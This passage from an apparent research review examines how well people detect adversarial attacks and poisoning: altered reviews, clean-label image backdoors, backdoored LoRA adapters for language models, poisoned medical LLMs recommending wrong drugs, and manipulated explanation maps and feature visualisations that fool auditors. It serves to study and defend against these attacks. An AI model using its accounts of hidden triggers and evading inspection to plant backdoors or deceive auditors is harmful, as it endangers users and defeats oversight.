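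The useful traces in this field are therefore visible, and analysts can describe them. Over six meetings, Draganovic's team and the company's staff looked through phishing pages and agreed on nine visual signs, including an altered logo, an odd font and an unusual login form. Participants in the survey had mentioned some of the same signs without prompting. The company is using this work to improve its detector, so that it can apply the analysts' knowledge to pages they never see.

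But none of this measures how well the analysts spot fakes. Draganovic and colleagues received only pages that analysts had confirmed as phishing, so their sample left out any fake that had fooled the analysts. The analysts, in turn, see only the pages that the detector finds doubtful. If an alteration works so well that the detector finds no resemblance to any brand, the page passes as harmless and no analyst sees it.

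Even for confirmed cases, how a page got past the detector is partly guesswork. According to the appendix to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, two researchers inferred the tricks in the 100 published pages by looking at them, and certainty would require asking the criminals.

Attackers can also use specialist knowledge. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 attempts, respectively.

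*TraceScope* (2026) describes phishing pages that show nothing suspicious until the visitor ticks a box or moves a slider, or that load the fake form after a delay. A screenshot like those in the two phishing studies would not reveal the phishing, so an analyst has to use the page while protecting her own computer from it. In the TraceScope system, an AI agent does this in an isolated browser and saves what it finds as evidence. In a test on 241 phishing pages and 467 harmless ones, the system caught 78% of the phishing pages, and 94% of the pages it flagged were phishing. An analyst can review the saved evidence without opening a dangerous page, but she sees only what the agent's clicks brought up.

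## Experiments: altered text and poisoned training samples

An attacker can change a pixel by one level in 255 without anyone noticing, but a replaced word is visible to every reader. The altered text must therefore still sound as if a person wrote it and keep its original meaning, since a scam message that no longer makes sense won't deceive anyone. Any fluent reader can judge both, so ordinary people may have a better chance of catching altered text than altered pictures.

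Most of the attacks that researchers have tested on readers are word-substitution attacks, in which a program replaces a few words, often with near-synonyms, until the model changes its answer. For years, nearly all the evidence on how people perceive these texts came from the attacks' designers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, list 15 papers that introduced attacks on text. Three of the papers included no tests on readers, and eight used between two and six readers.

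### What readers notice in altered reviews

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine published attacks on models that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. They showed the altered reviews to 378 adults, 200 of whom came from a paid crowdsourcing site. Each participant first read ten reviews of up to 50 words, one at a time. Five of the ten had been altered, and nobody saw two versions of the same review. Participants said whether each review was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They knew that a program might have replaced some words, but not how it chose the replacements.

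Participants flagged 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones, which is much better than guessing. But if an attacker had altered one review in a hundred, an inspector with these rates would flag about 35 untouched reviews for every altered one she caught.

The table compares the nine attacks. The third column gives the share of reviews that participants labelled with the original sentiment, and the last gives the average clarity on a scale from 1 to 4.

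| Attack | Flagged as altered | Original sentiment survived | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% | 3.06 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% | 2.88 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 87.5% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.72 |
| BERTAttack | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.40 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% | 2.71 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.26 |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 2.34 |
| All altered reviews | 60.3% | 71.9% | 2.60 |
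| Untouched reviews | 21.4% | 88.8% | 3.44 |

Participants flagged reviews altered by BAE and CLARE less often than those altered by most of the other attacks, but they identified the original sentiment in only 55% of them, little better than chance. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the rest of the sentence, but these words can still reverse its meaning, as when "good" replaces "bad".

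An altered review has to seem genuine and keep its meaning to get past a human reader. If these were independent, about 29% of the altered reviews would have done both. The real share may be higher, because the same garbled reviews probably fail on both counts.

Participants flagged as suspicious 86.8% of the altered reviews they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is hardly more than the rate for untouched reviews. Part of this difference may arise because readers who suspect a text also rate it as less clear. Reviews also looked more suspicious when the attack had replaced more words.

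Even in the reviews they flagged as altered, participants picked out only 45% of the replaced words. In a later part of the survey, when they knew how many words the program had replaced, they found 52%.

Native speakers were no better than other participants at catching altered reviews. Participants with a professional command of English caught 64.6% of them, while native speakers and people with limited English each caught between 54% and 57%. The professional group may have been better at the task, or only more inclined to suspect a text.

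Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar mistakes don't make readers suspicious. They report that participants found errors more often in altered reviews they accepted as human (73.0%) than in those they flagged (44.6%). The answers were probably reversed in the analysis, because the questionnaire asked whether the text *respected* the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If so, participants flagged 73.0% of the altered reviews they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought correct, as one would expect. A reversal would also explain why CLARE had the highest reported rate of errors (53.8%) when participants saw the altered text alone, but the lowest rate of added errors (16.4%) when they compared it with the original.

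### When people choose the words

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people, who know what sounds natural, can disguise alterations better than a program. They asked 43 crowdworkers to replace words in film reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The crowdworkers saw how each change affected the model's answer, and they changed that answer on 48.8% of 170 reviews.

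Another 120 people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews on a five-point scale, and a further 120 rated their naturalness on a similar scale. Among the reviews where the edits had changed the model's answer, the original sentiment survived in 58% of those edited by people and in 82% to 93% of those edited by four attack programs. In the other 42% of the human-edited reviews, the raters agreed with the model's new answer, so the crowdworkers had changed the sentiment and the model had classified it correctly. When the crowdworkers' edits did not change the model's answer, the original sentiment survived 90% of the time.

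The raters found the edited reviews nearly as natural as the originals. Among successful attacks that kept the sentiment, the average naturalness rating fell by 0.50 points for human edits and by at most 0.67 for program edits. In one example, a program changed "dullest" to "deepest" in a scathing review. The model's classification switched from negative to positive, but the raters still thought the review very negative and rated its naturalness 4.3, compared with 4.5 for the original.

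These raters were not looking for tampering, so the study does not show how often people would detect it. But the small drop in naturalness suggests that a reader with no warning would often keep reading. Clumsy words are also easier to hide in reviews, because reviews already contain errors. An automatic grammar checker found an average of 10.8 errors in each unedited review, and between 11.0 and 11.7 after editing by people or by three of the four programs. Reviews edited by the fourth program, BAE, averaged 15.0.

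Texts altered by BAE kept their original sentiment in 82% of cases in the study by Mozes and colleagues and in 55% of cases in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The difference may come from text length. Film reviews on the site that both studies used often run to hundreds of words, and one misleading word matters less in them than in a text of 50 words. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per review and left out ties, which removes some careless answers. Neither study covers formal writing, where an odd word might stand out more.

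### What gives a poisoned record away

An attacker who poisons training data has more freedom than one who alters someone else's review. They can write a record from scratch, or have a language model write it, and it doesn't have to resemble an original. But the record has to teach the model something false, and in the simplest attacks an inspector can see the falsehood.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by adding a yellow square to pictures of stop signs and labelling them "speed limit". A person inspecting the data could notice either the square or the wrong label. Researchers soon found ways to make the trigger much fainter, for example by slightly warping the picture, but the wrong label still revealed the poisoned samples.

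A label that looks wrong is an unreliable sign of poisoning, because ordinary datasets also contain many labels that a reader would dispute. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants' labels for untouched reviews matched the dataset 88.8% of the time. Suppose an attacker reverses the labels of 100 reviews in a dataset of 10,000. At that rate, an inspector who flagged every label she disagreed with would catch about 89 of them and also flag about 1,110 untouched reviews. She would do better with pictures of road signs, most of which are easier to label.

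An inspector can't find clean-label poisoning by looking for wrong labels, because the attacker puts the yellow square only on real speed-limit signs. The square is still visible. Adding the square alone works poorly, because the network can learn to recognise the signs themselves and ignore it. Attackers therefore also distort the signs to make them harder to recognise, so that the network relies more on the square. An inspector may notice this distortion as well as the square.

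Later attacks reduced these traces as well. According to the review of earlier work in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, some used stripes or reflections as triggers, and reflections are common in ordinary photographs. In another type, the trigger appears only when the model is in use, so an inspector who checked every training picture for it would find none. The attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training pictures so that, inside the network, they resemble pictures with the trigger.

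Generated training images make inspection even harder. Developers with few photographs now often add generated images, which have their own flaws, so an inspector who notices a strange texture can't easily tell whether it comes from the attacker or the image generator.

### Picking one item out of five

Forced-choice tests make people find the poisoned samples themselves, unlike the visual analytics tools that mark poisoned records for the user. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 briefed participants chose among five images and picked the poisoned one 19.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that 34 students recognised the text containing a trigger from less than 20% to 97% of the time, depending on how natural it sounded.

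The researchers who designed the attacks ran both tests. They decided how strong to make the alteration, which items to show and what to tell participants, and they wanted people to fail. This probably makes inspectors look worse than they are. Something similar happened with text attacks, where Dyrmishi and colleagues found that earlier small studies, mostly run by the attacks' designers, had overestimated how well the attacks would get past readers.

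Small samples can push a score in either direction, but they make it easier to conclude that an attack is invisible. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each participant made one choice per trigger, so the 97% is 33 of 34 people. If all 34 had guessed, between 3 and 12 (9% to 35%) would usually have been right. A score slightly below 20% is therefore not evidence that a trigger misled people.

The image test also had few participants, but they made many choices. If each of them judged all 200 groups from each of the three image collections, as the reported percentages suggest, the average comes from 12,000 choices. With pure guessing, that average would fall within about 0.7 percentage points of 20% in 95% of tests, so the group had almost no ability to find the poisoned images. One participant could still have had some skill, because someone who was right 30% of the time would have raised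 the average by only half a percentage point.

The format overstates how well inspectors would do at work, where nobody tells them that one item in five is bad. One in five was also the share of poisoned images in the targeted class, but an inspector would not know which class had been attacked. The share would be 2% across a collection with ten classes of equal size, and about 0.1% across the 196 classes in the collection of car photographs. Inspectors may also have time to check only a sample of the images.

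In a real dataset, the attacker usually repeats the same trigger in many records, so an inspector might become suspicious when she meets the same sentence for the tenth time. These tests remove that clue. The text test shows people each trigger sentence only once, so in this respect it underestimates how well inspectors can detect triggers. Repetition helps less with images if each trace is too faint to see.

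The participants' preparation probably also lowered their scores. The researchers told the 20 people in the image test about the typical features of triggers, but had designed their own trigger to be hard to see. People who check datasets for a living would have more time to learn what triggers look like.

Chen and colleagues studied LoRA adapters, small add-ons that people download to adapt a large language model to a task. They asked 34 participants to choose the least natural of five inputs to the model. When one input was a note about a property dispute that ended with a sentence in capital letters demanding private details, 97% of participants chose it. When the researchers replaced this trigger sentence with an unremarkable pointer to an official website, only 15 of the 34 (44%) chose the input, while the attack succeeded almost as often (80% of the time instead of 82%). After a similar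 change to another trigger, 8 of 34 participants chose correctly, which is within the range of guessing.

The two lowest scores came from triggers that are topics. One backdoor makes a medical chatbot recommend a particular company's drug whenever a question involves a basketball player. A question about a basketball player's injury is ordinary and contains no unnatural wording for people to notice.

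These were inputs to a finished model. A training record would have been easier to judge because it would show the question together with the answer the attacker wants, and a reader might wonder why that answer recommends the company's product for a basketball injury. But someone who downloads an adapter often can't read its training records. Chen and colleagues found that the complete training data was public for only 35 of the 311 adapters they examined.

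### Reading what a poisoned model writes

An inspector who cannot see the training data can still read the model's answers. This matters most in medicine, where a fluent answer may be dangerous. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a language model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

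Anyone who relied on those tests would have missed the poisoning. Alber and colleagues built an automatic filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Of the answers it flagged, 81.3% were harmful, and a clinician would have to recognise the rest as false alarms.

Clinicians can only do this if they notice what is wrong with an answer, and automatic measures of quality are a poor guide to whether they would. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) trained a biomedical language model on poisoned examples so that its answers about breast cancer care would name drugs of the attacker's choice. An oncology expert helped them prepare 44 test questions with correct answers. To measure how well the attack was hidden, they scored answers automatically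 for fluency and for similarity to a reference answer. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones, and the team concluded that standard measures could hardly distinguish the two.

These scores mostly reflect wording. In the team's example, the poisoned model recommends mesna for pain where a clean one would recommend Tylenol, and the sentence is equally fluent with either drug name. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. An oncologist would probably notice the mistake, but a patient asking the model about her pain might not.

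## Experiments: whether explanation maps help the inspector

When a chatbot recommends mesna for pain, an oncologist can object because she knows what the drug does. An inspector may have no such reason to object to a slightly altered photograph, because it still looks ordinary. An explanation map might help by showing which parts of the picture influenced the model's answer. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a dog "violin" and the map highlights an empty patch of lawn. The photograph looks normal, but the inspector can see that a lawn is a strange reason to answer "violin".

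### How a map could expose an attack

Some methods calculate a map from the network's gradients, which measure how much the score for the predicted label would change if a pixel changed slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

Here s is the score and xᵢ is the value of the pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients to weight the channels of the last layer and adds them up, which gives a coarser map. Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. They cover parts of the picture and record how the score changes. LIME, for example, divides the picture into n segments, hides many random combinations of them and fits a simple sum to the scores:

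s ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The segments with the largest positive weights make up the explanation.

A map can expose an attack only if the attack makes the model rely on something that looks irrelevant, as a yellow square in a corner may do. If an attack spreads tiny changes over the whole picture, the map could still highlight the dog, just as it would for a correct answer, and the inspector may conclude that the model recognised the dog in the normal way. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias. People who see a highlighted object assume that the network used it, although the network may have used other features and the map may be wrong.

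### Predicting a model's mistakes

The best evidence that maps help comes from *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. In each trial, participants saw a photograph and chose which of two labels the network had given it. If the network was wrong, the options were its answer and the correct one, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for one photograph of an accordion. If the network was right, the alternative was the class it most often confused with the correct one.

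Folke and colleagues divided 160 people into four equal groups. The groups saw either no explanation, maps, example photographs, or both maps and examples. The examples were four photographs, two for each label, chosen to lead a learner to the network's answer. The 89 trials were split almost evenly among natural adversarial photographs, the network's mistakes on standard photographs, and its correct answers.

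The results are reported as a logistic regression, in which each condition raises or lowers a number c, and the share of right answers is 1/(1 + e^(−c)). For adversarial photographs without an explanation, c is −1.06, which gives 26% right answers. A map adds 1.01 to c, which raises the share to 49%. The table shows the same calculation for every condition.

| Explanation | Adversarial photographs | Mistakes on standard photographs | Correct answers |
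|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Map | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Map and examples | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without an explanation, participants usually assumed that the network would classify an image as they did, so they predicted the correct label and misjudged the network's answer whenever it made a mistake. Maps weakened that assumption, most of all for the adversarial photographs. Folke and colleagues think this is because the network tends to rely on strange features in such pictures, and a map makes them visible. Their coefficients for these photographs (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples) suggest that the benefit of maps was closer to twice that of examples, although they describe it as about four times.

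Maps raised people's hit rate for adversarial photographs from 26% to 49% and their false-alarm rate from 3% to 5%. A score of 49% on a two-way choice is close to chance, but people with maps were also right on 95% of the network's correct answers, and someone guessing would have been right on only half of those. If the maps had only made people more suspicious, false alarms would probably have risen more. Because both rates roughly doubled, however, the share of warnings that were right would hardly change.

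Participants in this experiment didn't see the network's label. An inspector usually sees it, and can reject "breastplate" as the label for an accordion without a map. The experiment therefore tests whether people can predict a network's mistakes, which helps in deciding when to rely on it, but not whether they can detect an attack. Folke and colleagues chose natural photographs partly because they expected crafted images to be easier, since attacks often distort images visibly. Some attacks do, but in the bird survey people missed almost all the smallest changes. The experiment didn't test whether a map looks strange after such a small change.

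### Accepting or rejecting the label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a network's label for an image was right. About half judged everyday pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. In each set, a third of the images had correct labels, a third were ordinary mistakes by the network, and a third were adversarial examples at ε = 16. Weaker attacks mostly stopped working when the researchers saved the images as JPEG files. Participants didn't know which images were adversarial.

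Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label. Most groups also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two were maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the picture that most increases the score. The third was a map of the most prominent object in the picture, made by a separate program without using the classifier. The fourth was three training photographs from the predicted class that the network treats as most similar to the picture.

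| Shown in addition to the confidence score | Right decisions, ImageNet | Right decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People with a Grad-CAM map did about as well as people with a map that had nothing to do with the classifier, so they can't have learned much from seeing which parts of the image influenced it. Nguyen and colleagues explain that heat maps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on the dogs.

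On the attacked ImageNet pictures, people who saw training photographs rejected 75% of the wrong labels, about four percentage points more than those who saw only the confidence score. People who saw explanation maps did about as well as the confidence-score group, or a little better. On the attacked dog pictures, every kind of explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label. A bright patch on a dog's body doesn't help a layperson tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, and photographs of a very similar breed may persuade them that the network is right.

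Training in machine learning did not make Grad-CAM more useful. Nguyen and colleagues gave the ImageNet task to 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps rejected the label on 32 of 46 attacked images (70%), and the six who saw training photographs did so on 47 of 64 (73%). The gap was larger on unattacked images, 67% against 78%, but with so few people either difference could be due to chance.

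None of these participants had to say whether a wrong label came from an attack or from an ordinary mistake.

### When the explanation replaces the picture

In an earlier experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept an attacked model's answers. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked ImageNet pictures from 20 classes, reducing a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They showed each attacked picture to five crowdworkers and asked whether the network's new label was relevant to it. In another round, workers saw only the eight segments of the picture that LIME ranked most important for the new label. Stock and Cisse counted a label as accepted if at least four of the five workers said yes.

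Workers accepted 22.01% of the wrong labels when they saw the whole picture and 30.80% when they saw only the explanation. Stock and Cisse argue that the network's official accuracy understates its robustness, because people often find its answer reasonable, and that explanations lessen the effect of the remaining mistakes. When they counted accepted labels as correct, the network's error rate fell from 92.04% to 76.78% with whole pictures and to 70.68% with explanations.

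This argument has some merit, because ImageNet gives each picture only one official label and many pictures contain several objects. In a related test without any attack, all five workers agreed with 39.76% of the answers that officially counted as mistakes. Some of the labels produced by the attack probably fit the pictures too. One attack changed the label of a jeep to "ambulance", and the explanation map highlighted a red cross. In another case, the map highlighted an object that supported the label "tripod".

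However, this can't explain why acceptance rose by nearly nine points when workers saw less of each picture, because the pictures and labels were the same in both rounds. Stock and Cisse say some explanations created an ambiguous context that made the label plausible, as with pictures the network labelled "torch" and "honeycomb". A fragment of texture may look like honeycomb until the viewer sees the rest of the object.

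Outlining the important segments on the whole picture could separate the two effects. Workers who had overlooked a real tripod would still accept the label, while those misled by a fragment would probably reject it. Showing fragments of unattacked pictures with deliberately wrong labels would also test how readily people accept any label when they see only a fragment. Stock and Cisse report neither test.

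Both effects are harmful for an inspector looking for attacks. The attack had changed a correct answer in every one of these pictures, so whenever the workers found the new label reasonable, they missed the attack. The tripod case is harmless for someone who only wants a sensible caption, but an attacker who can change the answer in that picture may be able to do so in others. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary explanation maps, however, because they leave the whole picture visible.

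### Planted triggers as an answer key

Tests on people can't show whether a map failed because it marked the wrong place or because the viewer misread it. A backdoor helps separate these causes, because the researcher who planted it knows which pixels caused the model's answer. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 models built on three kinds of image network and automatically tested seven explanation methods on 100 pictures, without human viewers.

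Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the brightest part of each map and calculated two scores. The overlap score is the area shared by the rectangle and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1, and two regions of equal size that share two-thirds of their area score 0.5. For the recovery rate, they replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the clean original and counted how often the model returned to the correct label. This rate is the benchmark's closest measure of how often a method found the part of the trigger that mattered.

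In half of the models, eight triggers led to eight different labels. The table gives the averages for these 18 models, calculated from each model's published figure.

| Method | How it works | Average overlap | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Hides segments | 0.34 | 97% |
| Occlusion | Slides a covering window over the picture | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | Changes groups of pixels together | 0.44 | 82% |
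| Backpropagation | Gradients | 0.42 | 78% |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and channels of the last layer | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Combines Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 66% |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, positive signals only | 0.48 | 63% |

LIME almost always covered enough of the trigger to undo its effect, but its overlap score was the second lowest. Its rectangles probably took in a lot of the surrounding picture, so an inspector would know roughly where the trigger was but not what it looked like. Occlusion and feature ablation did better when the trigger was in a corner than when its position varied, because they divide the picture in a fixed way that may split a trigger.

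Large triggers were harder to mark than small ones. In the other 18 models, the trigger was a single grey square. LIME's recovery rate was 86% to 98% when the square was 20 pixels wide and 60% to 81% when it was 60 pixels wide. An inspector needs the least help with a large square, since she can see it for herself. In one example, a picture of a harvester has a bright yellow square in the corner, and the model labels the picture "tench", a kind of fish. The map highlights the hay, so it could only distract an inspector from the square, which anyone would notice.

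Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the benchmark doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change of label. If the network also used something else in the picture, a map could correctly mark it and still lose points. They propose a stricter backdoor benchmark and list conditions that any such test should meet, including an answer key that researchers can verify and a score that changes whenever the map does.

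These scores leave out false alarms, because every picture contained a trigger. Adebayo and colleagues tested for false alarms in their study of spurious signals. They added a tag to pictures and gave them to two models, one that relied on the tag and one that ignored it. They then scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On dog photographs, the simplest gradient map scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it, which wrongly suggested that the second model relied on the tag slightly more. On X-rays of hands, used to estimate the age of children's bones, the model that relied on the tag did score higher, but only by 0.65 to 0.56.

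These maps probably highlight a conspicuous sticker whether or not it affects the model's answer. An inspector who finds a sticker and sees that the map is bright there may therefore mistake this for confirmation that the sticker changed the answer. A better test, which needs no map, would be to cover the sticker and run the model again.

A good automatic score does not guarantee that a map will help people. Nguyen and colleagues compared their participants' decisions with three standard scores for how well a map's bright area matches the object in the picture. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 no relationship. The scores concern objects, not triggers, but these weak correlations are a reason to doubt that a benchmark can replace a test with inspectors.

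### When the attacker can change the map

McCoppin and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate explanation maps as well as the images they explain. The maps are therefore least reliable in the cases where the inspector wants them. An inspector who trusts a map that the attacker controls may do worse than one with no map.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector's queue contains ten attacked images and that she would question four of them from the picture and label alone. With explanation maps the attacker hasn't manipulated, she catches seven. If the attacker makes all ten maps look normal, she catches at most four. She may catch only two, because maps that highlight the right object could reassure her about the other two she would have questioned. If she opens only images with odd maps, she catches none.

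A normal-looking map no longer justifies skipping an item, though an odd one is still worth investigating. An inspector with a long queue mostly uses maps to decide what to skip. She is also unlikely to know whether her attacker can manipulate maps, so she can't tell how far to trust them. McCoppin and colleagues point to methods that make maps harder to manipulate, but they think the problem remains for analysts who use older methods or look at unfamiliar kinds of objects. They also cite a review that found little research on how attacks affect users' trust.

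Studies that ask people whether they trust a map don't fill this gap. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study of 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 pairs of images and maps without knowing which of three differently trained models had produced each map. They rated whether the explanation was sufficient to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings help in choosing a readable map, but trust is only good if people withhold it when the model is wrong.

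### Whether a generated image represents a neuron

Maps explain one answer at a time, whereas feature visualisations, the generated images used in many neuron displays, are meant to show what a neuron responds to in general. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw pictures that strongly activate part of a network and had to choose which of two new pictures would do the same. They were right 82% of the time with generated images, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that activated the same part, they were right 92% of the time, and were also faster and more confident.

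The advantage was smaller in a harder task modelled on "what if" questions. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports 67% accuracy with feature visualisations and 60% with no reference pictures. Other displays, including ordinary and blurred photographs, helped about as much.

These tests leave open whether a feature visualisation can be badly wrong about a neuron. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Don't trust your eyes* with two kinds of experiment and a proof. In the first experiment, they modified a trained network so that certain units behaved normally on photographs but differently when someone generated a feature visualisation. A unit that still responded to feathers could then have a visualisation showing a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Changing the visualisations for the whole last layer lowered the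 network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy.

Tampering with a network to make its feature visualisations misleading requires access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues doubt that it is common. But a developer who downloads a network can't rule it out, and an accuracy test would not reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations are not a reliable way for an outsider, such as a regulator, to audit a model.

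They then looked for a similar problem in InceptionV1, the network in the Massif example, which nobody had tampered with. If the generated image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on its way through the network as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues measured this layer by layer with a rank correlation r, and put the results on a common scale:

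similarity = (r_image − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_image compares photographs of a class with the generated image for that class, r_same compares photographs within a class, and r_different compares photographs from different classes. If these were 0.24, 0.60 and 0.20 (invented values), the similarity would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes the generated image like a photograph of the same class, and 0 means that it processes the image like a photograph of a different class.

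Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. Photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizza produced activations about as similar to the generated cat's as photographs of cats did. Similarity increased only in the last third. The low scores matter more in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects, than in the earliest layers. A good picture of a cat should have a cat's parts, but it needn't have the fine texture of a photograph. The test covered only images generated for units in the last layer, whose meaning is known because each stands for one class. Inspection tools mostly display images for units in earlier layers, and those could be better or worse.

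### What the proof rules out

In the proof, Geirhos and colleagues treat a neuron as a function f that turns an input x into an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the visualisation works perfectly and gives the user the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The user then tries to predict f(x) for a new input.

She can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. Her error will then never exceed

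(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. For any neuron f, there is another neuron f′ with exactly the same visualisation on which the inspector's method is wrong by at least this much. A related theorem shows that she can't even be sure to predict correctly whether the activation will be closer to the highest value or the lowest. Both results hold for neural networks in general, including trained ones, and the second also holds for convex functions, which are much simpler.

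Suppose two neurons both reach their highest activation, 1, on the same image of feathers. One responds at 0.9 to every photograph of a bird, and the other responds at 0.05 to everything except that image. A user who sees only the image that activates each neuron most will see the same picture for both. A third neuron could share that picture and also respond at 0.95 to a yellow square that triggers a backdoor, and the user would have no reason to suspect it. An attacker's trigger only has to activate the neuron enough, so it need not be the input that activates it most.

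Guarantees are possible when the user knows a lot about the neuron beforehand. If f is a straight line with a single input number, the two extremes determine everything in between. If she knows a low limit on how fast its activation can change with the input, she can at least tell which extreme a new input's activation is closer to. Real image networks have hundreds of thousands of input numbers, and their users rarely know a useful limit of this kind.

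The proof is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that feature visualisations usually mislead. People who were right 82% of the time with generated images had learned something, so visualisations must mislead less for many real neurons than for the neurons in the proof. But people in that experiment had to recognise pictures that strongly activate a unit, which are the pictures most like a visualisation. The experiment didn't test moderate responses, or unrelated patterns that also activate the unit.

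Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network and form ideas, but not to confirm those ideas. They also recommend combining the visualisations with real photographs that activate the same neuron. AEVis and Massif already show patches of real images. The advice is good, although they note that someone can manipulate the choice of photographs too, and a collection of clean photographs is unlikely to contain the trigger.

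They also recommend running the similarity test on any new visualisation method. An inspector could run it on a suspicious network, where a unit that processes photographs and generated images differently should score low. But an untampered InceptionV1 also scored low on most of its layers, so she couldn't tell from a low score whether someone had altered the network.

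## Blind tests: searching a whole model for a planted fault

The most direct way to find out whether people can recognise an altered network is a blind test, in which they search for a fault that someone else has planted. Whoever planted the fault knows what it is and can check every conclusion the searchers reach.

A test that fully imitated an inspector's work would include some sound models, to measure false alarms. The searchers would not know what the fault was, which of the model's answers to examine, or whether anyone had tampered with the model. In most studies, they know at least one of these things.

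### Twelve triggers in an image network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors, which they call trojans, in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used three kinds of trigger, four of each, and a person could recognise all of them.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
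|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that is really in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

An explanation map can show a trigger only if the inspector has a photograph that contains one. Casper and colleagues gave 16 explanation methods such photographs and measured how well each method's map matched the picture pasted in as the trigger. Most did little better than a simple program that outlines edges. Only occlusion, which also did well in the trigger benchmark by Lin and colleagues, beat that program consistently.

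The main test used nine methods that don't need photographs containing the trigger. Some were versions of feature visualisation, and others searched for a patch that, when pasted into a photograph, makes the network give a chosen answer. If forks make the network answer "cicada", such a search may produce a patch that looks like a fork. One method then searched about 265,000 real image patches for ones that affect the network in the same way.

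Each method made 100 pictures for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. They then recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants had to pick the correct answer from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

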